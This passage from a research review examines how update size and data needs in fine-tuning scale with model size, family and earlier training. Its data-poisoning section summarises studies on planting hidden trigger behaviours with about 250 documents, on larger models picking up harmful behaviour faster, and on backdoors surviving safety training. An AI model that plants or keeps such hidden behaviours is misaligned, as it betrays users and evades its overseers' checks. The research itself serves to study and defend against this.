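The 3B model first passes with 504 trained numbers and the 7B model with 196. The alternative is to require 95% of the gain from full fine-tuning:

3B: 32.7 + 0.95 × (48.0 − 32.7) = 47.2

7B: 40.3 + 0.95 × (55.2 − 40.3) = 54.5

The second target is only about 2 points higher than the first, but the 3B model misses it even with 129,024 numbers. The 7B model needs 100,352 to reach it, 512 times as many as it needed for the first target.

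Other cutoffs change the comparison just as much:

| Target | 3B | 7B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the gain | 252 | 13 | 19 |
| 80% of the gain | 252 | 196 | 1.3 |
| 90% of the gain | 129,024 | 392 | 329 |
| 95% of the gain | over 129,024 | 100,352 | over 1.3 |
| 95% of the full score | 504 | 196 | 2.6 |

The larger model needs fewer numbers at every cutoff, but the ratio between the two models is close to arbitrary because scores change so little near the top of the curve that where a model crosses the cutoff depends on chance. With 392 numbers, the 7B model falls less than 0.1 point short of 95% of the gain. Solving one more of the 30 AIME problems would raise its average by 0.56 points and reduce the required update from 100,352 numbers to 392. Both models also scored lower with several thousand numbers than with a few hundred.

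The update sizes tested also distort the comparison. Each row of the first table uses the same setting for both models, such as one trained number per weight matrix (252 for the 3B model and 196 for the 7B) or two (504 and 392). The 3B model has 36 layers and the 7B has 28, so every setting gives the 3B model 29% more trained numbers. This accounts for the whole difference between the models in the update size needed to reach 80% of the gain. It is fairer to compare how much of the gap each model recovers at each setting, and the 7B model recovers more in all six rows.

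Even that comparison depends on the starting scores, and those borrowed for the 7B model belong to a different model. All six test scores, before training and after full fine-tuning, match those that *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports for the Qwen2.5-7B base model, not the instruction-tuned version. If the instruction-tuned version starts above 43.2%, which is 3 points higher than in the table, even an update of 100,352 numbers recovers less than 95% of the gain. If it starts at 50%, an update of 196 numbers recovers 62% of the gain instead of 87%, and that 62% is less than the 3B model recovers with 252 numbers.

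A third model in the same experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adds to this doubt. This specialised version is as large as the general 7B model, but an update of 196 numbers recovered only 29% of its gain, and one of 100,352 numbers recovered 80%. No small update brought it to 95% of its full score. The label suggests that TinyLoRA started from the same base version of this model as Zeng and colleagues did. If so, the specialised model's starting score is correct, and the general model may look easy to change partly because its own starting score is too low.

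Repeating the comparison exactly would also take some guesswork. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which reimplements TinyLoRA, notes that the original paper doesn't specify how to draw the random matrices or whether all weight matrices use the same ones. Whether they use the same ones matters when the whole model shares one list of trained numbers. At r = 2, the matrix R has only four entries, so a fifth number adds nothing unless the random matrices differ between weight matrices.

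### Evidence from other methods

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports an S-shaped relation between the number of trained parameters and the gap recovered across model sizes. The shared shape does not imply that larger models need smaller updates. The paper's ranges for the number of parameters needed are wide enough to be consistent with either a tenfold fall as models grow or no change.

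In SFT with ordinary adapters, the absolute number can rise. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared LoRA ranks on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with two datasets. A rank of 32 was nearly enough at both sizes, with a loss within 0.003 nats of that at rank 64. A rank-32 adapter has 2.25% as many parameters as the 4B model and 1.56% as many as the 8B model:

4B: 0.0225 × 4 billion = 90 million

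8B: 0.0156 × 8 billion = 125 million

So the share fell by almost a third while the number rose by almost 40%. A loss target is stricter than a test-score target because the model must predict every token well, including the wording.

Results are more mixed for models that process images and text. In *Towards Higher Effective Rank in Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning using Khatri–Rao Product* (2025), smaller models benefited from larger adapters, but larger models did no better with adapters larger than the smallest ones tried, and some became less accurate. But the adapter sizes depended on each model's dimensions, so the larger models may not have needed fewer parameters in absolute terms.

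Larger models also need smaller updates when updates are measured by program length. In experiments by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Olmo3-32B beat Olmo3-7B's best GSM8K score with a program less than a thousandth as long as the 7B model's. But that score is low for the 32B model. To get near its own best score, it needed about a quarter of the bits that the 7B model needed for its best.

### Why a larger model might need less

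Larger models may need smaller updates because they have learned more of the task before fine-tuning. Experiments that hold size fixed support this. Intrinsic dimension fell as a single model went through pretraining, and Kane and colleagues found that models needed fewer trained parameters to show behaviours they already had. Post-training, which left the number of parameters unchanged in the following example, can have an even larger effect. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed a program of 50 billion bits to get the SmolLM3 base model to its best GSM8K score of 58.4%. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved its score little. Its post-training data included the GSM8K training problems, which could explain part of the change.

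If this is the main reason, size matters only because larger models usually learn more from their training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is hard to explain this way, because it had more mathematical training than the general model but needed larger updates. It may have been worse at something else the tests require, such as following instructions about the answer format.

A higher starting score can also make the required update look smaller. On GSM8K, Zeng and colleagues measured these scores before and after full RL:

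| Qwen2.5 base model | Before | After | 95% of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 36.7% | 49.5% | 47.0% |
| 1.5B | 55.7% | 74.4% | 70.7% |
| 7B | 88.2% | 91.7% | 87.1% |
| 14B | 91.6% | 94.4% | 89.7% |
| 32B | 92.9% | 95.9% | 91.1% |

The three largest models pass the 95% mark before any training, so they would need no trained parameters. The two smallest need about 80% of the gain from training to reach it. A plot of required update size against model size would therefore fall steeply even if larger models were no easier to change. This effect is weaker on the average of six tests, where the share of the gain needed falls only from about 90% for the two smallest models to 80% for the two largest. The effect also can't explain the early results on intrinsic dimension, where all the models started at the level of guessing.

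The remaining explanation is that larger models have more good solutions close to their current weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this without training. They added small random changes to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured the share of changed models that outscored the original by a given margin. This share rose steadily with model size. The changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others.

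If a fraction f of random changes help, finding one takes about 1/f attempts, and recording which attempt worked takes about log2(1/f) bits. That is about 10 bits if one change in 1,000 helps, and 3.3 bits if one in ten does. A high starting score can't explain the rise in this share, because it leaves the model less room to improve by a fixed margin.

The size of the random changes might explain some of the trend. Gan and Isola added the same amount of noise per weight at every model size. Since the length of a random change grows with the square root of the number of weights, the 32B model moved eight times as far as the 0.5B model. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) instead relates the trend to the width of the region of weights in which a behaviour appears. Across 72 pairs of models and behaviours, random search found an improved model for none of the pairs in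 the quarter with the narrowest regions and for 17% of those in the quarter with the widest. The correlation between width and the share of successful changes was moderate, at 0.43.

Random changes to the weights may not be necessary for the improvements, though. Gan and Isola also built a practical method that picks the best 50 of up to 5,000 changed models and lets them vote on each answer. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, kept the model frozen and added a fixed random number to the output score of each token in the vocabulary. They then selected and voted in the same way. Using OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH500, the competition problems, they got these results:

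| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged model, one answer | 63.3% |
| Unchanged model, vote over 50 varied answers | 77.7% |
| Best 50 of 5,000 random weight changes, vote | 80.7% |
| Best 50 of 1,000 random output changes, vote | 81.3% |

Most of the gain therefore comes from voting over varied answers. Changing the outputs also worked about as well as changing the weights in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful structure near the weights, and their comparison is more about groups of 50 voting models than about the share of single changes that help. But a change that only makes some tokens more likely can't add mathematical knowledge, so any improvement must come from what the model could already do.

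## Do larger models need fewer examples?

A larger model usually needs fewer fine-tuning examples to reach a given loss, just as it usually needs a smaller update. A model ten times the size needs about a hundredth of the data, according to an early estimate. Later work suggests that extra examples help large and small models about equally in relative terms, so most of the larger model's advantage seems to come from a better starting point. Model size made no visible difference to the number of documents needed to teach one simple rule in pretraining. For every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not.

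### Effective data transferred

The idea that larger models need fewer examples comes from pretraining. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens and fewer training steps. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates this result.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, looked for a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained models of many sizes to predict Python code, some from scratch and others after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When fine-tuning data were scarce, it followed a power law:

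D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. The constants k, α and β come from fitting the formula to the results. For models pretrained on English, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

Suppose a model with 100 million parameters trains on 40 million characters of Python. The formula gives:

19,000 × 40,000,000^0.18 × 100,000,000^0.38 ≈ 490 million characters

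A model with 1 billion parameters reaches the same D_T with only 310,000 characters:

19,000 × 310,000^0.18 × 1,000,000,000^0.38 ≈ 490 million characters

The larger model therefore needs about 130 times less data, a factor of 10^(β/α) that Hernandez and colleagues round to 100. Equal D_T means roughly equal loss only while a shortage of data limits the models. In that range, models trained from scratch on the same dataset ended at about the same loss whatever their size.

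The formula is approximate. In one of the paper's examples, pretraining a model with 40 million parameters was worth about 1,000 times the fine-tuning data, while the formula gives a little under 500.

The factor of 130 also depends on the pretraining data. When half of the pretraining text was code in other programming languages, β stayed at 0.38 but α fell to 0.096. By the same calculation, a model ten times larger would then need about 9,000 times less Python. The factor rose because extra Python helped less, not because size helped more, so it took far more Python to make up for a smaller model.

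Hernandez and colleagues tested only ordinary next-token prediction on Python. They used training settings chosen for pretraining, and on the smallest datasets training ended before the learning rate had finished its initial rise. On large Python datasets, pretraining hurt their smallest models, which reached a lower loss when trained from scratch. They call this effect ossification.

### A joint law for size and data

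Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, predicted the loss itself. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation from English into German and Chinese, and on summarising news in several languages. Their law is:

L = A / (N^α × D^β) + E

L is the loss on new examples, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. E is the part of the loss that neither a larger model nor more data removes, and A is a constant. The exponents α and β measure how quickly the rest of the loss falls with size and with data. (They share their names with the exponents in the 2021 law but have different meanings.)

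A model twice as large reaches the same loss with 2^(α/β) times less data, and one ten times as large with 10^(α/β) times less. The fitted exponents give these savings:

| Task and method | α (size) | β (data) | Data saved, model twice as large | Data saved, model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, full fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.15 | 11 times | 2,900 times |
| Chinese, full fine-tuning | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5 times | 270 times |
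| Summaries, full fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.087 | 7 times | 570 times |
| German, LoRA | 0.36 | 0.081 | 22 times | 28,000 times |
| Chinese, LoRA | 0.31 | 0.025 | 5,400 times | 2.5 trillion times |
| Summaries, LoRA | 0.11 | 0.03 | 13 times | 4,600 times |

For full fine-tuning, the figures for doubling model size are more credible than those for a tenfold increase, because they can stay within the range of the experiments. If a 1-billion-parameter model needs 4 million German sentence pairs, a 2-billion-parameter model needs about 360,000. By the same law, a 10-billion-parameter model would need about 1,400, which is far below the 100,000 pairs in the smallest German dataset used for full fine-tuning.

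The figure of 2.5 trillion is meaningless as a forecast, because dividing any dataset in the experiments by it would leave a tiny fraction of one example. The figure is this large because β is close to zero, which means doubling the data removes only 1.7% of the reducible loss. Raising β from 0.025 to 0.03 would cut the factor from 2.5 trillion to about 20 billion. The law also predicted the 16-billion-parameter model poorly in this case, partly because that model's pretraining had been unstable.

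Whether larger models need fewer examples also depends on whether the target is a fixed loss or a proportional reduction in loss. A larger model needs fewer examples to reach a fixed loss because it starts from a lower one. In this law, however, doubling the data removes the same share of the reducible loss at every model size. With full fine-tuning on German, halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times the data whether the model is small or large.

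Model size mattered more than pretraining data. For full fine-tuning on German, ten times as much pretraining data would cut the number of examples needed by a factor of about 25, and ten times as many parameters would cut it by a factor of 2,900. But Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining data using checkpoints saved partway through a single run, which they acknowledge is not ideal. They also expect that pretraining data could matter more for open-ended writing than for translation and summaries.

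*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different law, which leaves out model size and puts a limit on what pretraining can save:

L = (G + A × p^−α) × f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining tokens plus one, and f is the number of fine-tuning examples. More pretraining shrinks the term with A but leaves G unchanged. So the model needs some examples of the task however long pretraining lasts, and it needs many if G is large.

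### What later laws changed

Most work from 2025 and 2026 focuses more on how to measure data than on model size. *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) separates the number of examples from their average length, because a few long examples and many short ones can contain the same number of tokens but have different effects. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea of effective data transferred within fine-tuning, so that examples from one subject count partly towards another. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), which concerns models that search for relevant documents, describes efforts to account for repeated passes over the same data, each of which adds less information than the last.

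Other changes concern very small datasets. With no fine-tuning examples, the law of Zhang and colleagues predicts an infinite loss. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) uses a "rectified" law from earlier work, which adds a term for "pre-learned data size", in effect treating the model as if it had already trained on some examples of the task. This law has no term for model size, since the model's size does not change during a fine-tune. *LENSLLM* (2025) reports that the power law holds only above a certain dataset size, and that the loss follows a different pattern below it. A law fitted to hundreds of thousands of translations may therefore be of little use for predicting the loss after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples.

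*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* is the most direct recent test of size. It covers Qwen3 and Llama models from 0.6 billion parameters up to a few much larger ones, the largest with 235 billion, on four datasets from commercial customers. With 5,000 examples, the best loss fell steadily as model size increased on every dataset. In a separate experiment on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, tripling the number of examples always lowered the loss, by an amount that depended mostly on the dataset rather than on model size.

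This fits the joint law fairly well. Larger models did better with the same data, but extra data helped them about as much as it helped smaller models. A developer therefore cannot predict from model size alone how many examples a task needs.

### 250 documents at every size

All of these laws concern loss averaged over many tokens. The number of examples needed to establish one specific behaviour can follow a different pattern. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied how many planted documents it takes in pretraining to give a model a hidden rule to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appears. At all four sizes tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not.

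The largest models also trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect therefore depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data.

"Near-constant" is a loose description, because the study tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents. The minimum could be 110 at one model size and 240 at another, and the results would not show the difference. The results still rule out a saving as large as the one for Python. The 13-billion-parameter model is about 22 times as large as the smallest, so by the 2021 law it would need several hundred times less data. If 250 documents were just enough for the smallest model, one document would then be enough for the largest.

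In the main experiment, larger models were also trained on more ordinary text, so two opposite effects could have cancelled out. Larger models might need fewer documents, while more ordinary text might dilute those documents. But Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes of model on half and on twice the usual amount of text and got similar results, which suggests that neither effect is strong. A simple rule may also take a certain number of training steps to learn, whatever the model's size.

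The evidence that the number of examples needed stays constant across model sizes comes only from pretraining. In fine-tuning, the same team varied the amount of harmless data but not model size, so the results don't show that a fine-tune needs the same number of examples at 8 billion parameters as at 800 billion. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many planted examples were needed to teach the rule, and experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo gave similar results. However, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning cases in which adding harmless data strengthened the unwanted effect.

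The count also differs greatly from the information the rule requires. Each document contained about 650 random tokens on average, drawn from a vocabulary of roughly 200,000:

650 tokens × log2(200,000) ≈ 650 × 17.6 ≈ 11,000 bits

The 250 documents therefore supplied nearly 3 million bits of random text. The rule fits in one short sentence, or a few hundred bits of plain text. Almost none of the 3 million bits could help a model learn the rule, because the random tokens in one document do not help predict those in another. Like the coin flips, these tokens would add nothing to the excess description length.

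Damage to a model's general quality does depend on the share of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced a fraction ε of the pretraining tokens with corrupted ones and measured the model's perplexity on clean text, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C × ε^a, and both C and a rose with model size. A larger C means more damage, but a larger exponent a means that the damage shrinks faster as ε falls. Larger models could therefore be more sensitive than smaller ones to a large share of bad data, but not to a tiny one.

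### Larger models change faster

Larger models take up new behaviour faster in fine-tuning experiments across a wide range of sizes. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) compared 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They trained each model on the same datasets, in which a small share of the examples showed an unwanted behaviour, and scored how much of that behaviour it had picked up.

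After five passes through the data, larger models had changed more on average:

| Behaviour | Extra score for a model ten times as large (scale of 0 to 1) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code under a certain condition | 0.06 | 0.129 |

The middle column shows the paper's regression results after conversion, assuming the regressions use natural logarithms. The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if model size had no effect. The p-values are good evidence of a trend for the first two behaviours and weak evidence for the third.

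In one series, Gemma 2, larger models instead picked up less of the harmful and biased behaviour than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this could come from distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The smallest Gemma 2 model may also have been unusually easy to change. The effect of size on emergent misalignment likewise varied, depending on the data.

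The study trained every model on the same data and compared their final scores, so this trend doesn't show how many examples each model needs. Some of the difference in harmful answers may also come from larger models writing better, because the score depends on how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as on whether the model complies.

Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the trend. Larger models may learn more from each example in general, or their safety training may be easier to remove. They propose testing this by comparing harmful with harmless behaviours. If the trend were equally strong for both, the first explanation would be more likely.

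### Pulled back towards pretraining

If larger models change more easily, they might also lose a change more easily. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. It consists of resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. Rebound is a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to that behaviour quickly when further training pushes it that way, and to return faster the more it was fine-tuned beforehand.

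Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses all its training data together. When new data arrive, the model gets worse at compressing the old datasets, and the smaller ones suffer more:

loss of compression on a dataset ∝ 1 / size of the dataset

Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining and fine-tuning data to two springs joined end to end. The smaller fine-tuning dataset is the softer spring, which stretches further under the same pull. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as fine-tuning, a small amount of new data would do about 1,000 times as much damage to what the model learned in fine-tuning as to what it learned in pretraining. The theory assumes that the model trains on all the data at once, whereas in practice fine-tuning comes after pretraining. It also makes an assumption about how the data are distributed, which Ji and colleagues name as its main weakness.

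To test rebound, researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started with better scores but lost them faster. The scores then levelled off. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later.

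The same pattern appeared in tests on TinyLlama, a small open model, where size stayed constant. Among versions saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, those with more pretraining fell faster. Larger models often get more pretraining data too, so data might account for some of the apparent effect of size.

The test of resistance shows no clear effect of size. Ji and colleagues saved each model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on text from later ones and later versions on text from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier text gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. Averaged over nine comparisons per model, the difference was 0.024 for Llama-2-7B and 0.022 for Llama-2-13B. The two directions also used different texts, and those from the earlier versions may simply have been easier to predict.

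### Acquiring a change and keeping it

The two sets of results are compatible. Bowen and colleagues measured how fast a model acquires a change. Ji and colleagues meant to measure how well a model keeps a change, but they did so by training it on examples of the opposite behaviour. A model that learns quickly from any examples would also lose the change quickly in that test, even if pretraining gave it no particular tendency to revert.

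Other kinds of further training would help to separate the two explanations:

| Further training | If larger models just learn faster | If pretraining pulls larger models back harder |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the opposite behaviour | They lose the change faster | They lose the change faster |
| Unrelated examples | Size makes little difference | They lose the change faster |
| The same two datasets in reverse order | They change faster in both directions | They change faster only towards pretraining |

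A fair comparison would also require training all the models to show the behaviour equally strongly before trying to remove it. Otherwise, a larger model that had learned the behaviour more strongly would have more of it to lose.

Some evidence comes from further training that does not directly oppose the change, but little of it compares model sizes. Souly and colleagues found that a hidden rule learned by a 6.9-billion-parameter model weakened slowly as they continued pretraining the model on ordinary text. In other tests, rules learned in pretraining did not survive post-training. These experiments used fairly small models and supervised fine-tuning.

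Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models can be better at keeping a change. According to Bowen and colleagues, safety training in that work was less effective at removing hidden behaviours from larger models than from smaller ones. Elasticity alone would suggest the opposite if safety training contradicted the hidden behaviour. But safety training may leave such a behaviour largely untouched, because the model shows it only under a condition missing from the training examples. A larger model could then keep the hidden behaviour even if it quickly loses behaviours that new examples contradict.

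## How much depends on a model's family, architecture and earlier training?

Models of the same size can need very different amounts of fine-tuning. In the TinyLoRA experiments, Qwen2.5 models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama 3 models to reach the same score in school mathematics. Large and small models of the same family often differ by no more than this. Most of the difference between Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 probably comes from what the models learned before fine-tuning, which may include some of the test problems. Architecture also matters, mainly because an update works better in some parts of a model than in others.

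### Qwen and Llama with tiny updates

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with RL on GSM8K. With 100 trained numbers, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 74% over three runs, while a Llama model of the same size reached 60%. Among larger models, training a single number raised Qwen's score by about 5 points. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, but reached 85% with 500.

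The factor of ten compares final scores rather than gains. If Qwen starts with a higher score, it needs a smaller gain to reach a given score. Larger models can look easier to change partly for the same reason. Morris and colleagues suggest that details of architecture or pretraining could explain the difference, but they tested only mathematics.

Earlier training can matter this much even within one family, as the LIMO results for an older and a newer Qwen model of the same size showed.

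### Had Qwen seen the problems before?

Test problems often circulate online with their solutions, so a model may have trained on them. Researchers call this contamination. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for it by giving models the first 60% of each problem and checking whether they completed the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
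|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen scored 2% and Llama 1%. This pattern is hard to explain without contamination.

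The TinyLoRA results partly follow the same pattern. With 13 trained numbers, the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered most of the gap on MATH500, AMC and AIME 2024, where Qwen shows signs of contamination. It recovered little of the gap on Minerva Math, where Qwen shows almost no signs of contamination. But Minerva Math is also harder, and the starting scores used in this comparison are doubtful.

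The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are strong evidence that contamination isn't the whole explanation. If it were, this model should have been easier to improve with a tiny update than the general model, because it completed more than twice as many MATH500 problems. But training 196 numbers lowered its MATH500 score from 63.6% to 62.0%, while the general model reached 76.6% with an update of the same size. The six tests in the table also don't include GSM8K, where the tenfold difference between families was measured.

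Answer format again accounts for part of the gains. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen base models scored much lower on MATH500 with the official chat template than without it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from RL only brought it back to the score it got without the template before RL.

### Training on random rewards

Another way to test the explanation is to reward answers at random. Such rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must have another source. In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards improved Qwen models' performance in mathematics but did not help Llama models.

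Wu, Zhang and colleagues explain how this could happen. GRPO, the RL method they used, limits how far an update can usefully move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its previous value. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards push it about equally in both directions. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit applies, so on balance random rewards make likely tokens even more likely. If the model has memorised the answers, those tokens will often be correct. Other researchers dispute that this effect explains the gains.

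To rule out memorised answers, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five steps and, separately, on 700 with ten. Because the answers were long decimals that the model would almost never match exactly, the reward depended on how close it came:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

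Here a is the model's answer and b is the right one. Qwen improved steadily with this reward and beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, but it made no reliable progress with random rewards. The researchers conclude that contamination was the main reason random rewards had worked on MATH500.

Even when trained with correct rewards, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not beat the best of its 16 attempts before training. Qwen therefore learned more than Llama from problems that neither model could have seen before, so contamination can't explain the difference.

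Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, reached a different conclusion about random rewards by adding logic puzzles. They used two tests: SynLogic, a collection of synthetic puzzles, and the Operation section of KOR-Bench, which is designed to depend little on prior knowledge. The training puzzles for both tests came from SynLogic. Neither model could complete any truncated Operation puzzle word for word, so contamination is unlikely for that test.

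| Model and test | Untrained | Random rewards | One example | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 30.3% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 69.2% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 10.2% | 0.8% | 42.6% |
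| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 21.0% |

Random rewards and single examples helped both Qwen and Llama on Operation, but neither helped Llama in mathematics. On SynLogic, where both models started close to zero, a single example did not help, while the full training set with correct rewards brought large gains. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that random rewards and single examples help when a model is already good at the task, whether or not it has seen the test. They measure how good it is by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Accuracy on a single attempt would not have predicted the results, since Llama started higher on MATH500 than Qwen did on Operation.

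Format may also explain some of these gains. Rewarding Llama only for using the right format raised its Operation score to 68.8%, almost as much as random rewards did. For Qwen, the same reward gave 37.2%, well below the 53.6% from random rewards.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Qwen may not already have been good at long calculations with exact decimal answers. If so, both explanations predict that random rewards will fail. Results from newer Qwen models don't settle the question either. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B also improves when training rewards incorrect answers, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B do not. The paper treats this as a sign of contamination, but its test with truncated problems suggests that Qwen3-8B relies less on memorised answers than Qwen2.5-Math-7B does.

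### Results that rest on Qwen and mathematics

Many of the results in which fine-tuning needed the least data or the fewest parameters come from Qwen models on mathematics. They include the large gains from one training problem, the 13-parameter updates and the finding in TinyLoRA that larger models need fewer trained parameters. If contamination explains these results, they still correctly measure how little it takes to change a test score. But they would show how few bits it takes to bring out solutions the model had already stored, and a task without published solutions could need far more.

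Contamination could also distort the comparison between model sizes. A larger model can store more of its pretraining text, so it might have memorized more of the test problems and need a smaller update for that reason alone.

Some of the evidence for small updates comes from models other than Qwen. In experiments by Thinking Machines, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B. Short programs also greatly improved Olmo3-32B. But the adapters take millions of bits and the programs take thousands, both far more than 208. Repeating the TinyLoRA experiments on newly generated problems, with Qwen and Llama models that start from similar scores, would show how much of the tenfold difference remains.

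### One model at different stages of training

Models from different families differ in many ways at once. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training, so size and architecture stayed the same. The researchers trained each version with RL for 500 steps on synthetic school mathematics problems.

After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, RL did almost nothing, even with correct rewards. After 3.9 trillion tokens, the model solved only 2.5% of the problems before RL, but correct rewards raised its score by 79.5 points on average. Random rewards added only 4.3 points. The next stage, mid-training, used more carefully chosen and task-focused text. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the model scored 13.5% before RL, and random rewards raised that by an average of 26.8 points, mostly because four of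 the eight runs did very well.

A model's starting score can therefore be a poor predictor of how it will respond to training. Two versions that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the same correct rewards. Since the problems were synthetic, leaked test answers are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Mao and colleagues tested whether the later model improved more only because it wrote better answers for training to reinforce. They trained the last version from pretraining and the first from mid-training on identical answers with identical random rewards. The earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5 when the answers came from the earlier version, compared with 2.9 and 13.7 points when they came from the later one. Something in the starting weights must account for the later version's larger gains.

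Even the problems were partly unnecessary. In another test, random tokens replaced each question, but the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and set out the answer in a certain way. In the best of 32 runs with random rewards, the score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, no run scored above 23% at any point. The training's only information about the task came from the instruction, which adds perhaps a few hundred bits, and from picking the best of 32 runs, which can add up to 5 bits.

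However, random rewards don't reliably improve a model. Across 12 versions from mid-training, their average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may have learned to produce answers more reliably without getting better at arithmetic.

A model's reachability is the best average score it can reach with a given kind of training and a fixed budget. Task complexity is the reverse measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a fixed score.

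### What post-training does to task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how task complexity changes over a model's training. With random starting weights, the best program they found for Olmo3-7B solved 1.1% of GSM8K problems. After pretraining, the best one solved 67.6%, but reaching that score took about 5 million bits. Reaching SmolLM3's best score took about 50 billion bits.

The 10,000-fold difference between these two models is probably misleading, because the upper limit for SmolLM3 is very loose. If a program could store the compressed training examples instead of the fine-tuned weights, the difference would shrink to about sixfold.

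In the post-trained versions of both models, increasing program length beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. For Olmo3-7B, that length is a 500-fold reduction. The pattern was the same on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable rules.

The task still requires this information after post-training, but much of it has moved from the program into the weights, which task complexity does not count. Olmo3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens, which could easily have supplied the information that the shorter program leaves out.

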